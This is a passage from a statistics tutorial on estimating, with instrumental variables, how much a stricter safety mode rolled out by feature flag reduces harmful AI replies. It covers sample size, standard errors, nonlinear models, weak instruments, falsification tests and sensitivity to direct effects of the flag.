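Suppose 40% of users have zero exposure with the flag off and 30% have zero exposure with it on. With the flag off, the formula $V=F(X\mid Z)$ gives every user with zero exposure a rank of 0.4, although their true ranks run from 0 to 0.4. With the flag on, only users whose true rank is 0.4 get a computed rank of 0.4. If we compared harm rates at that computed rank with the flag off and on, we would be comparing a broad mixture of users with a narrow group, and the difference would partly reflect differences between the users themselves.

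The interval method of Han and Kaido from the previous section also covers users at zero, and gives bounds on the effect. We can also use only the ranks at which exposure is strictly between 0 and 1 in both waves. If 15% of users have full exposure with the flag off and 30% with it on, those are the ranks from 0.4 to 0.7. The method works as before for these users, but they are only 30% of all users, and the estimate excludes the flagged accounts and the people who use only old apps.

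Light users add to the clusters at 0 and 1 even if they have several devices. Someone who sends one message in a month has an exposure of 0 or 1, and someone who sends two can have only 0, 0.5 or 1. Measuring exposure over a longer period or restricting the analysis to frequent users helps. The platform should identify frequent users from their activity before the rollout, because the mode may change how much people write.

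## Sample size and standard errors when harm is rare

The harm rates in the running example are exact, but a real platform has to estimate them from a limited number of graded messages. When only 50 in 100,000 messages end in harm, even a large log contains few harmful replies, and chance alone can produce a difference as large as the flag's effect.

### How many messages the comparison needs

A test's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Analysts usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If messages are independent, the number needed in each arm to detect a fall from 50 to 38 is

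$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}\approx\frac{7.85\times0.00088}{0.00012^2}\approx480{,}000$$

where $p_0=0.00050$ and $p_1=0.00038$. A log of that size should contain about 240 harmful replies with the flag off and 182 with it on, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on those two counts. The standard error of the difference is 4.3 per 100,000, so an estimate of −12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to −4. For compliers, the estimate is −30 and the interval runs from −51 to −9. The company could conclude that the mode helps, but not whether it prevents 10 harms per 100,000 messages or 50. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many messages.

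Extrapolating beyond compliers takes even more data. In the linear formula for the average effect, an error of 1 in the harm rate of exposed users with the flag on moved the estimate by 2. With 480,000 messages per arm, that rate has a standard error of 4.2. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 5 million messages from those users alone.

Messages from the same user are not independent. If each user sends $m$ messages and any two of them have a correlation of $\kappa$ in harm, the required sample is multiplied by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\kappa$. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.95, so the test needs about 935,000 messages per arm, from 47,000 users. When harm is this rare, a correlation of 0.05 means that very few users account for most of it. This correlation would arise if all the harm came from 1% of users, each of whom got a harmful reply to one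 message in 20. The differences between the three groups in the running example produce a correlation below 0.001. A platform can estimate the correlation from its own logs before launch.

Heavy users increase the required sample size further. Suppose a fifth of users send four times as many messages as the rest, and the average is still 20 per user. Then $m$, the sender's message count averaged over messages, becomes 31, and the test needs 1.2 million messages per arm.

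### When the flag changes exposure only slightly

Halving the change in exposure roughly quadruples the required sample size. If the flag worked for only half of the rollout group, harm would fall by 6 instead of 12, and the test would need 2 million independent messages per arm. A test of the prompt for an optional strict mode, which raised use from 10% to 18% and lowered harm from 48 to 46.4, would need about 29 million per arm.

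The easiest remedy is to exclude users whom the flag cannot affect, if the platform can identify them from records made before launch. Without users on old app versions, harm falls from 70 to 50, and the test needs 235,000 messages per arm instead of 480,000. If the analyst can also exclude the flagged accounts, harm falls from 60 to 30 and 78,000 messages per arm are enough. The complier effect is the same in all three cases. Excluding users because they did not get the mode would be a mistake, since that information exists only after assignment and differs between the arms.

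### Grading fewer messages

Platforms usually have plenty of messages, but grading them is expensive. A risk score that is easy to compute can direct the grading to where harm is likely. Suppose the riskiest 1% of messages account for 80% of the harmful replies. The platform grades all of them and a random 5% of the rest, and counts each harmful reply in the 5% sample as 20. The estimated harm rate is then correct on average even if the score is poor, because the weights depend only on the sampling rates.

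The estimate is noisier per logged message, so each arm now needs 2.3 million messages. But the platform grades only 6% of them, about 137,000, which is 71% less grading than before. The weak point is the low-score sample, which should contain only about 12 harmful replies with the flag off and 9 with it on. These few replies produce five-sixths of the variance, and a single false alarm by the grader counts as 20 harmful replies, just as a real one does.

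Sampling can also reduce how much clustering inflates the variance. If the platform grades one random message from each of 480,000 users per arm, no two graded messages come from the same user, so the design effect is 1.

### Linear, count and probit models

With a random flag and no other variables, linear, count and probit models all reproduce the rates of 50 and 38 exactly. They differ in how they apply one coefficient to users with different levels of risk. A linear model subtracts the same number of harms from everyone. A count model, such as Poisson regression, applies the same percentage cut. A probit model shifts everyone by the same distance on a normal scale. The table applies the compliers' effect, a drop from 60 to 30, to the other two groups.

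| Model | Flagged accounts, 150 without the mode | Old apps, 20 without the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 120 | −10 |
| Count | 75 | 10 |
| Probit | 79 | 9 |
| Truth | 90 | 16 |

The count and probit models nearly agree because, for rare outcomes, a shift on the normal scale is close to a percentage change. The count model is easier to use because it needs only one row per user, with the number of harmful replies as the outcome and the number of messages as the exposure, and its coefficient converts directly to a percentage. A probit model places a harm rate of 50 per 100,000 at 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so its results depend on the far tail of a normal distribution, and there is no reason to think that distribution describes harm.

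For an on/off safeguard, the linear model remains the best choice for the main estimate. Its negative prediction for old apps doesn't matter if the company reports only the complier effect. The company can also calculate the percentage reduction without a nonlinear model, because the compliers' two harm rates, already calculated as 60 and 30, give a cut of 50%.

### Predicted exposure and residuals in nonlinear models

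Putting predicted exposure into an exponential model turned a 50% cut into 47% in an earlier example. In a probit model, the error takes a different form. Exposure is the sum of its prediction and its residual, so replacing exposure with the prediction leaves the residual in the error term:

$$\alpha+\beta D+\rho v+\varepsilon=\alpha+\beta\hat D+\big[(\beta+\rho)v+\varepsilon\big]$$

The larger error need not bias a linear regression. Probit coefficients, however, are relative to the size of the error, so a larger error shrinks them. If $\varepsilon$ has variance one and $v$ is normal and independent of the flag, the probit model estimates $\beta/\sqrt{1+(\beta+\rho)^2\sigma_v^2}$ instead of $\beta$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of $v$. With on/off exposure, the spread of $v$ depends on the flag, so no single factor can correct the coefficient.

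Adding the residual also fails for on/off exposure in most cases. Take the running example without the flagged accounts, so that half of users are in the rollout group, half have old apps, and nobody has the mode with the flag off. With the flag off, the harm rate is 40 and the residual is 0. With it on, exposed users have a rate of 30 and a residual of 0.5, and unexposed users have a rate of 20 and a residual of −0.5. Without the mode, harm halves from 40 to 20 as the residual falls by 0.5, so an exponential model predicts that it would double to 80 as the residual rises by 0.5. The estimated cut is therefore from 80 to 30, or 62.5%, but the true cut is from 60 to 30, or 50%. A linear model gives the correct 60 because it adds 20 instead of doubling. The generalized residual doesn't help, because here it is a multiple of the ordinary one.

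*Local average treatment effects estimation via substantive model compatible multiple imputation* (2018) states that, for residual inclusion to be consistent in a logistic model, never-takers and compliers must have the same average outcome without the treatment. This condition rules out the selection that the residual is supposed to correct. In the example, the averages are 20 for never-takers and 60 for compliers, so the condition does not hold.

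*Comparing 2SLS vs 2SRI for Binary Outcomes and Binary Exposures* (Basu, Coe and Chapman, 2017) reached the same conclusion with simulations that varied how rare the outcome and the treatment were. Two-stage least squares recovered the complier effect in every scenario, while residual inclusion was generally biased for both the complier effect and the average effect. Generalized residuals gave the least bias for the average effect. According to *A general approach to evaluating the bias of 2 stage instrumental* (2018), the bias grows as unrecorded causes differ more in how they affect treatment and outcome. This is a likely problem on a platform, where an old phone may determine exposure almost completely but have little effect on harm.

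The main alternative is a *bivariate probit*, which models exposure and harm jointly with correlated normal errors. In the simulations with normal errors in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*, the generalized-residual control function underestimated the average effect by 2.7% when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, by 11.6% at 0.5 and by 50.6% at 0.8. The bivariate probit's estimates were within 0.4% of the true effect. But on data that satisfied the control function's assumptions, the control function was unbiased and the bivariate probit's estimate was 13% too high. An analyst can't tell which kind of data a real log contains, so a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both.

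### Standard errors that include the first stage

The second regression in a control function treats the residual as data, although the analyst calculated it from estimated coefficients. Its ordinary standard errors therefore leave out one source of uncertainty. For a probit with a control function, *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* gives the full variance of the coefficients, before division by the number of observations, as

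$$H^{-1}\big(S+GV_1G'+GC'+CG'\big)H^{-1}$$

- $S$ is the variance of the *score*, each observation's pull on the coefficients of the harm equation. The ordinary formula stops here, with $H^{-1}SH^{-1}$.
- $V_1$ is the variance of the coefficients in the exposure equation, and $G$ measures how far the score moves when those coefficients change. Together, $GV_1G'$ is the uncertainty that the first stage passes on.
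- $C$ is the covariance between the noise in the two stages. It is zero if both equations are correct and observations are independent.
- $H$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficients move away from their best values. Its inverse converts variation in the score into variation in the coefficients.

$G$ is proportional to the coefficient on the residual, so the extra terms vanish if that coefficient is zero. The ordinary standard error is therefore valid for testing whether exposure was endogenous, but not for a confidence interval when it was. The average effect on harm also uses the estimated residuals directly, which adds another term. Stata's standard calculation omits this term, but in the paper's correctly specified simulations and its applications, the term changed the standard error by at most about 3%.

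The correction matters less when the outcome is rare. In one of the paper's checks on simulated data, it raised the standard error of the average effect by 16%, but the outcome in the paper's baseline design occurs about 45% of the time. In the running example's linear model, the ordinary formula understates the variance by only 0.02%, because the residual explains very little of the variation in a rare outcome. Ignoring clustering by user would understate the variance by almost half, so accounting for clustering should come first.

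The simplest way to account for both is a *bootstrap* that resamples users:

1. Draw users at random with replacement from each arm, up to the original number, and keep all of each user's messages and sampling weights.
2. Estimate the exposure equation again and calculate new residuals.
3. Estimate the harm equation with those residuals and record the effect.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded effects is the confidence interval.

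Reusing the original residuals in step 3 would bring back the error that the procedure is meant to remove. The alternative is to solve both stages as one system of equations, which gives standard errors that account for uncertainty in both. *One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026) describes Stata commands that do this for studies that use genes as instruments. The commands also have an option to fit only the two regressions, for use inside a bootstrap.

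An analyst can also use the bootstrap to see whether the estimate depends on a few users. Suppose one heavy user accounts for 40 of the 240 harmful replies with the flag off. About 37% of the resamples leave that user out, and in those the flag-off harm rate drops by around 8 per 100,000, which is most of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

### Few waves

If the platform randomized the order of waves, the analyst has to resample waves, because all users in a wave got their start date from the same draw. A platform with 10 million users and six waves has six independent units. Suppose three waves have the flag on and three do not yet, and harm rates differ between waves with a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000 for reasons unrelated to the mode. Even with unlimited messages, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 per 100,000. With so few waves, the 95% interval extends 2.78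 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so the estimate of −12 has a margin of error of 11.3.

The bootstrap works badly when there are few units to resample. With three waves per arm, it understates the standard error by about 18%, and multiplying that standard error by the usual 1.96 gives an interval that contains the true effect only about 81% of the time. By contrast, in a simulation with 100 clusters in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*, cluster-robust intervals contained the true effect 94.3% of the time.

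A *randomization test* avoids the approximation. The analyst recalculates the difference for every order of waves that the platform could have drawn, then counts how many of these differences are at least as extreme as the real one. With six waves, there are 20 ways to choose the three early ones, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. With eight waves, there are 70 ways to choose the four early ones, and the smallest p-value is 2.9%. Randomizing accounts within each wave is better still, because it gives millions of randomized units instead of six.

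### Weak instruments

An instrument is *weak* if it explains so little of exposure that the usual normal approximation fails. With a weak instrument, exposure and its residual are almost the same variable in a control function regression, so the regression can barely separate their coefficients. The estimate becomes unstable and tends toward the raw comparison, and its standard error can be far too small.

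In linear models, the usual check of an instrument's strength is whether its F-statistic in the exposure equation exceeds 10. A random flag on a large platform easily passes this check. Even the prompt that raised use of the strict mode by 8 percentage points would reach 10 with about 750 users, although detecting its effect on harm takes 29 million messages per arm. A high F-statistic therefore doesn't show that the log contains enough harm to measure an effect.

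The F-statistic can also be misleading for probit models. *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (Frazier, Renault and colleagues, 2021) shows that the model weights the instrument's variation by the normal density at each person's predicted risk. That density is close to zero for anyone whose outcome is nearly certain. In the paper's illustration, when the instrument's variance rose from 1 to 100, the share of that variance remaining after weighting fell by 96%. When harm is rare, almost everyone's outcome is nearly certain, so the few high-risk users supply most of the information.

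Frazier and colleagues' test measures how well the model's equations fit the data, then shifts the estimate slightly and measures the fit again. If the fit hardly changes, we can't distinguish the estimate from nearby values. If it gets much worse, the instrument is strong enough for ordinary standard errors. They apply the test to a study of whether US food aid prolongs civil conflict. The study's instrument had passed the conventional checks, but the test casts doubt on its strength. The test requires a linear exposure equation, so it suits exposure that varies by degree and does not cover an on/off mode.

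Ren's approach of testing candidate values one by one also works for the complier effect when the mode is on/off and the harm equation is linear. For each candidate effect $b$, the analyst tests whether the average of $Y-bD$ is the same with the flag on and off. With 480,000 independent messages per arm, the values that pass again run from −51 to −9, because the flag is strong.

### First stages fitted by machine learning

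If the flag is assigned at random, estimating the first stage doesn't require machine learning, because it involves only two exposure shares, one with the flag on and one with it off. Platforms may want to use machine learning when the instrument is random only among users with the same device, region and history, or when exposure varies with those features in complicated ways.

Overfitting is the most obvious danger. If a flexible model fits exactly which users had the mode, its residuals shrink to zero and the control function has no effect. In the running example, the estimate would return to the raw difference of +26.7. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by splitting users into groups and predicting each group's exposure with a model trained on the other groups.

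*Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (Yang and Kimoto, 2026) shows that an estimate that simply plugs in the learned first stage can inherit its error. This is a problem when that error shrinks slowly. If it shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, a log 100 times larger reduces it by 68% but reduces the ordinary standard error by 90%, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

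A nonlinear model can also have more than one solution. A control function model implies that its prediction errors average zero at every combination of the conditioning variables, such as the instrument and the estimated residual. Analysts usually check only a few averages, and several sets of coefficients may make those zero. Yang and Kimoto found four solutions to five standard equations for the output of Chilean factories, and the estimated effects of capital and of both kinds of labor changed sign between them. Of 1,001 alternative sets of equations, 493 had several solutions and 63 had none. Two-stage least squares avoids this problem because its equations are linear and have one solution whenever the instrument is relevant.

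Their remedy replaces the chosen averages with a comparison of all pairs of observations:

$$Q(\theta)=E\big[e_i(\theta)\,e_j(\theta)\,K(W_i,W_j)\big]$$

Here $e_i(\theta)$ is the prediction error for user $i$ under coefficients $\theta$, $W_i$ contains the conditioning variables, and $K$ is larger for pairs of users with similar $W$. With a suitable $K$, such as a bell curve in the distance between $W_i$ and $W_j$, $Q$ is zero only if the errors average zero at every value of $W$, so the choice of equations adds no extra solutions. If $W$ includes a learned residual, first-stage mistakes affect both the errors and the measure of similarity. The method uses cross-fitting and adds a correction that cancels the first-order effects of these mistakes on both. Its standard errors then shrink at the usual rate if the learner is accurate enough.

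Conditioning on the raw features that went into the learned variable, instead of on the variable itself, generally requires a stronger assumption. Yang and Kimoto tested this assumption with supermarket data on cereal. They compared conditioning on predicted retail prices with conditioning on what the store had paid for its stock, and the test rejected the substitution for four of five learning methods.

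The method still requires a correct model of harm and a valid control variable. For an on/off mode, even a perfectly learned exposure equation cannot yield a valid control variable.

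## Testing the instrument and allowing for imperfect exclusion

The standard errors in the previous section are correct only if the flag is a valid instrument. An analyst can confirm relevance directly from the log. Independence, exclusion and monotonicity concern outcomes that nobody observes, so the analyst can look for signs that these conditions fail but can't prove that they hold. Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, surveyed highly cited economics papers that use instruments and found that 51% report at least one check of this kind. If exclusion remains in doubt, the analyst can calculate how large a direct effect of the flag would have to be to change the conclusion.

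### Balance and placebo dates

The easiest check uses data from before launch. If the platform assigned the flag at random, the users who later got it should have had about the same harm rate and mix of prompts as everyone else. A clear difference means the assignment was not random or the records of it are wrong. Finding no difference is not evidence for exclusion, because the flag had not changed anything before launch.

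When harm is rare, comparing harm rates before launch is a weak test of whether the arms were balanced. Suppose each arm has 480,000 independent graded messages from the month before launch, with a harm rate of 50 per 100,000. The difference between the arms then has a margin of error of about 9 per 100,000. If the arm that later got the flag already had a harm rate 4 per 100,000 lower, the estimated effect of the mode would be wrong by 10 per 100,000, but a test at the 5% level would detect the imbalance only about 14% of the time. Comparing the prompt mix is more precise, because risky prompts are more common than harmful replies and a classifier that needs little compute can count them in every message. If 200 in 100,000 prompts are risky, the same number of messages gives a margin of error on the difference between arms of 9% of the risky share, compared with 18% of the harm rate.

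If the platform randomized only within regions and device types, the analyst has to compare users within those groups. Danieli and colleagues warn that a valid instrument can fail the check just because the regression adjusts for such controls too simply. A control can also bias the estimate when it is related to unrecorded causes of the outcome. *Identification of Average Responses with Endogenous Controls* (Chen and Kim, 2026) shows how this happens and proposes a test that compares the usual estimate with a more flexible one.

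A *placebo date* is a day before launch on which the analyst pretends the rollout began. The estimated effect should be zero. This check is most useful when the platform did not randomize its waves, because it shows whether their harm rates were already moving apart. For example, the news story that raised harm by 20% in both waves would appear as a placebo effect of +3, since the early wave started from a higher level. A placebo date in the last week before launch can also reveal that people reacted to the announcement. The check cannot detect another change the platform made on launch day.

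### Outcomes and users that the mode cannot affect

Suppose the analyst worries that the flag also gave users a newer underlying model. The stricter mode changes only replies to risky requests, so the error rate on programming questions should be the same in both arms. If it differs, the flag did something else as well, and exclusion is in doubt. The right outcome to test depends on the suspected change. Programming errors could reveal a new model but not the effect of a new button for reporting bad answers. Clicks on the button would also be a bad choice, because they would differ between the arms even if the button had no effect on harm.

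The analyst can also look for a switch that resembles the flag but cannot change exposure to the mode, and test whether it predicts harm. If it does, the rollout system may be giving new features to safer users first. Danieli and colleagues found that such tests are often run without holding the real instrument (here, the mode's flag) fixed. Only 24% of the surveyed papers with this kind of test reported holding it fixed. Suppose the platform is also trying out a new color scheme, and 80% of users with the mode's flag on have it, compared with 20% of the others. Users with the new colors average $0.8(38)+0.2(50)=40.4$ harms per 100,000 messages, and the rest average 47.6. The colors seem to prevent 7.2 harms per 100,000 messages, although they have no effect and the mode's flag is a good instrument. The difference disappears if the analyst compares users with the same setting of the mode's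 flag.

The most direct check of exclusion uses people whose exposure the flag cannot change. In the running example, these are the flagged accounts and the users of old apps, if the platform can identify both from records made before launch. If exclusion holds, their harm rates should be the same with the flag on and off. If harm on old apps fell from 20 to 16 when the flag came on, the mode could not be the reason. However, the check can only detect side effects that can reach the group being tested. An old app can't display a new reporting button, so its users would show no change even if the button reduced harm elsewhere. Flagged accounts are a better group for testing the button's effect because their apps support the mode and presumably the button too.

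### Agreement between instruments

A platform with two instruments can compare their estimates, which economists call an *overidentification test*. A platform with a single on/off flag can't run this test because it has only one estimate. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Parametric Separable Models* (Goff, Kédagni and Wu, 2023) shows that a linear model always fits the average outcomes at two values of an instrument, and that a third value makes the model testable.

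The running example had such a third value, the random group that got both the flag and a patch for old apps. Harm was 50 at 20% exposure and 38 at 60%, so a straight line predicts 32 at the third group's 80%, but the actual rate was 37.2. With enough data, the test would reject the model even though both instruments are valid. The flag changes exposure for the rollout group, for whom the mode prevents 30 harms per 100,000 messages, while the patch changes it for users of old apps, for whom the mode prevents 4. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) points out that valid instruments can fail this test when effects differ between people.

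Disagreement between two instruments is stronger evidence of a fault if both move the same users, as two random flags for the same version of the app would. Two instruments can also agree when both are wrong. Suppose two flags each raise exposure by 40 percentage points and lower harm by 16, but 4 of that 16 comes from a reporting button that each flag also gives everyone. Both estimates are then $-16/0.4=-40$, although the true effect is $-12/0.4=-30$.

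### Inequalities that a valid flag must satisfy

In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed that independence, exclusion and monotonicity together restrict what the log can look like. For a harmful outcome ($y=1$) and a harmless one ($y=0$),

$$P(Y=y,D=1\mid Z=1)\ \ge\ P(Y=y,D=1\mid Z=0)$$
$$P(Y=y,D=0\mid Z=0)\ \ge\ P(Y=y,D=0\mid Z=1)$$

*A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) explains why. The exposed users are always-takers and compliers when the flag is on, and only always-takers when it is off. If the flag is valid, it does not change the always-takers' outcomes, so the difference between the two sides of the first inequality is the share of users who are compliers and have outcome $y$ with the mode, which cannot be negative. The second inequality follows from the same argument applied to compliers'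 outcomes without the mode.

The table divides harms by all messages in the arm, including those of users with the other exposure.

| Harms per 100,000 messages in the whole arm | Flag on | Flag off | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among exposed users | 30 | 18 | on ≥ off |
| Among unexposed users | 8 | 32 | off ≥ on |

Both inequalities hold. Dividing the differences of 12 and 24 by the compliers' share of 0.4 gives the compliers' harm rates of 30 and 60, so the test amounts to checking whether either estimated rate is negative. The flu vaccine experiment narrowly fails the test because its estimated rate for vaccinated compliers is below zero. For harmless outcomes, the inequalities hold easily in the running example because compliers send 40% of messages and almost all of those messages cause no harm.

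Passing the test is only weak evidence that the flag affects harm solely through the mode. If the flag also lowered everyone's harm by 4 in some other way, the flag-on figures would become 27.6 and 6.4. Both inequalities would still hold, but the estimated effect of the mode would be −40 instead of −30. The first inequality would fail only if this direct reduction exceeded 20, at which point the estimate would be −80. Słoczyński and colleagues note that the test is least informative when the instrument changes exposure strongly. If nobody has a new safeguard without the flag, the flag-off figure for exposed users is zero and the first inequality cannot fail.

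A failure doesn't reveal which condition is wrong, as *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) explains. Dropping monotonicity leaves a much weaker test, which *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives as

$$P(Y=y,D=d\mid Z=0)+P(Y\ne y,D=d\mid Z=1)\le 1$$

In the running example, the largest of these sums is about 0.8, and harm is so rare that no plausible direct effect could raise that sum above 1. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) develops inequalities that help distinguish failures of exclusion from failures of assumptions like monotonicity.

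The inequalities can hold on average but fail in one group, so the analyst should also test them by country, device and account type. A simpler check is whether the flag raises exposure in every group. Słoczyński and colleagues ran such tests on three published designs. They found no evidence against a lottery for public health insurance or an instrument for retirement saving. The third design, which used assignment to Philadelphia's most lenient bail judge to estimate how pretrial detention affects sentences, clearly failed. Its standard estimate was that detention lengthened sentences by 666 days. When the researchers let the judge's effect on detention differ between groups of defendants, even in sign, the estimate fell to 130 days. Correcting for the bias from using so many instruments reduced it to 51 to 56 days, which chance could explain. Letting the effect differ between groups still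 assumes that the judge does not make detention more likely for some defendants and less likely for others in the same group.

### How large a direct effect would change the conclusion

Let $g$ be the average change in harm per 100,000 messages that the flag causes by routes other than the mode. The observed change of −12 includes $g$, so the effect of the mode on compliers is

$$\frac{-12-g}{0.4}$$

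| Direct effect of the flag, $g$ | +4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the mode on compliers | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

We can't determine from the log which column is right, because the four harm rates in the inequality table also fit a platform on which the flag's side effects lower everyone's harm rate by 4 per 100,000 messages and the mode prevents only 20. On that platform, compliers would have a harm rate of 56 with the flag off, 52 with only the flag's side effects, and 32 with the mode as well.

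The estimated effect falls to zero when $g$ equals −12, the whole difference between the arms, but a much smaller direct effect makes it statistically insignificant. With 480,000 independent messages per arm, the estimate of −30 has a margin of error of 21, so a direct effect of −3.6 is enough to bring zero into the 95% interval.

*Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) suggests estimating the direct effect in a group whose treatment the instrument does not affect, then using that estimate in the sensitivity analysis. In the running example, 192,000 of the 480,000 messages in each arm come from old apps. Even if their measured harm rate is the same with the flag on and off, the resulting estimate of zero direct effect has a margin of error of about 9. The direct effect could then be anywhere from −9 to +9, and the effect of the mode anywhere from −7.5 to −52.5. Ten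 times as many messages would narrow the range for the mode's effect to between −23 and −37.

The analyst also has to decide how to carry a direct effect from one group to another. Suppose the flag adds a reporting button, and harm among flagged accounts falls by 6%, from 90 to 84.6. Old apps can't show the button. If it also lowers the compliers' rate of 60 by 6%, then

$$g=0.2(-5.4)+0.4(-3.6)+0.4(0)\approx-2.5$$

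and the mode's effect is about −24. If the button instead prevents 5.4 harms in both groups, the effect is about −22. The choice matters little here, but measuring the 5.4 is hard. Estimating it to within 2 either way would take about 17 million messages per arm from flagged accounts alone.

The analyst can narrow the range without more data by using the release notes to list everything the flag changed besides the mode, who could see each change and which conversations it could affect. Suppose the only other change is a crisis hotline notice that appears when a user mentions suicide. With the flag off, the conversations that would have triggered the notice account for 6 harms per 100,000 messages. If the notice affects only those conversations and never causes harm, $g$ lies between −6 and 0, and the effect of the mode lies between −15 and −30. This reasoning requires a complete list, so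 an engineer should compare the release notes with the code that the flag controls.

All these calculations assume independence and monotonicity. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, drop monotonicity and calculate the range of average effects for any chosen degree of failure in exclusion or independence. They apply the method to a study that uses opening-weekend weather to estimate how moviegoers influence each other, and find that relatively small failures undermine the study's positive result. For rare harms, such ranges would be too wide to use without further assumptions, since the bounds on the average effect were too wide even under all four conditions.

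### Plausible exogeneity in a probit model

Economists call this kind of sensitivity analysis *plausible exogeneity*, after a 2012 paper by Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi. Instead of assuming that the direct effect is zero, the analyst states a range or a probability distribution for it. In November 2026, Luke Taylor and Jesper Wulff extended the approach to the control function probit in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*. For exposure that varies by degree, the model is

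$$\Pr(Y=1\mid D,Z,v)=\Phi(\alpha+\delta D+\gamma Z+\theta v)$$

where $v$ is the residual from the exposure regression and $\gamma$ is the direct effect of the instrument. The data cannot determine $\gamma$, because exposure is a linear combination of $Z$ and $v$, and changes in the other coefficients can offset any change in $\gamma$. The analyst therefore picks a value $\gamma_0$ and adds $\gamma_0Z$ as an *offset*, a term whose coefficient stays fixed while the software estimates the others. The exposure regression does not change. Each value of $\gamma_0$ gives an estimated effect and a standard error that accounts for both stages.

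If the analyst has stated a range for the direct effect $g$, each value in the range gives a confidence interval for the intervention's effect. The *union of confidence intervals* runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit of these intervals. In the running example's linear version, a range of −4 to 0 for $g$ gives a union from −51 to +1. In large samples, the union contains the true effect at least 95% of the time if the model is correct and the true direct effect is in the range. In Taylor and Wulff's simulations, the union contained the true effect in every sample when the range was right and in none when it was wrong, so choosing the range is the critical step.

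If the analyst has stated a distribution for $\gamma_0$, called a *prior*, the software draws a value from it, refits the model and adds random noise the size of the standard error. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. In the linear version, a normal prior for $g$ with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 gives an interval of about −47 to −3. This is narrower than the union and excludes zero, but its guarantee is weaker because the 95% coverage is an average over the direct effects that the prior allows. Coverage may be below 95% for any particular direct effect.

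It is easy to state the prior for the direct effect on the scale of the original harm equation, when it should be on the scale of the probit that includes the residual. In the original equation, the unobserved causes of harm have a variance of one. Adding the residual explains part of that variance and leaves $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in the exposure and harm equations. The probit rescales the remainder to one, which multiplies every coefficient by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With a correlation of 0.6 this factor is 1.25, so a direct effect of 0.20 on the original scale has to enter as 0.25.

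An analyst who enters 0.20 gets an interval that is too narrow. For wide priors, its coverage is 88.3% instead of 95%, and with a correlation of 0.8 it drops to 76.0%. A larger log doesn't improve coverage. Taylor and Wulff recommend stating the direct effect as a change in the probability of the outcome, which avoids confusing the two scales and is easier to judge. A fall in harm from 50 to 46 per 100,000 is a shift of only about 0.02 on the probit scale, and few people could say whether a shift of that size is plausible.

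### Three applications

Taylor and Wulff apply the method to three published studies. The first uses Catholic family background as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. The second estimates how a third child affects mothers' employment, and its instrument is whether the first two children are the same sex. The third tests whether strong Confucian clans reduce bank borrowing in China, using distance to the academies where the philosopher Zhu Xi taught as the instrument. The table gives percentage points, which in the clan study are per unit of the logarithm of clan density or distance.

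| Outcome | Model | Estimated effect | Direct effect that removes significance | Direct effect that removes the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school graduation | Linear | +15.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| | Bivariate probit | +7.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Mother's employment | Linear | −11.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| | Bivariate probit | −21.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Bank borrowing | Linear | −3.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| | Control function probit | −3.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

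The schooling result looks the weakest. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld estimated that a Catholic background directly raises graduation by 3.6 points, more than any of the thresholds for graduation. Their sample and controls were different, so the figure may not carry over exactly. For mothers' employment, the closest estimate comes from Dutch data, and its interval of −1.5 to 1.7 points is too wide to rule out a direct effect that would explain the whole linear estimate. In the clan study, a direct effect about 15% as large as distance's total effect on borrowing would make the result statistically insignificant, but reversing its sign would take a direct effect larger than that total.

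The probit results for mothers' employment appear more robust than the linear ones, but this offers little reassurance. Two-stage least squares estimates the effect on compliers, while the bivariate probit estimates an average effect over everyone, so the thresholds apply to different effects. The probit estimate is also unstable, moving from −21.1 to −12.6 when Taylor and Wulff added twin births as a second instrument.

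Schooling and a third child are on/off treatments, like the stricter mode, so a control function with a linear exposure regression no longer has a causal interpretation. Using the generalized residual requires the extra assumption that it captures everything about unobserved risk that is related to exposure. The same offset can be used in the bivariate probit, but that model assumes jointly normal errors. The conversion factor of 1.25 applies to neither method. In one simulation with generalized residuals, the interval at the true direct effect contained the truth 93.6% of the time without the conversion and 59.0% with it. The unions of intervals were also almost five times as wide as for a continuous treatment with the same assumed range.

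The linear formula suits the stricter mode better, because $g$ is in harms per 100,000 messages, the same unit as the evidence from placebo groups and release notes.

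## Checking the estimate against randomized tests and replayed conversations

When the analyst can't rule out a direct effect of the flag, evidence from outside the rollout can help. To get it, a platform can withhold the safeguard from a random group of users, or regenerate the replies to logged prompts, once with the safeguard and once without.

### What a random holdout identifies

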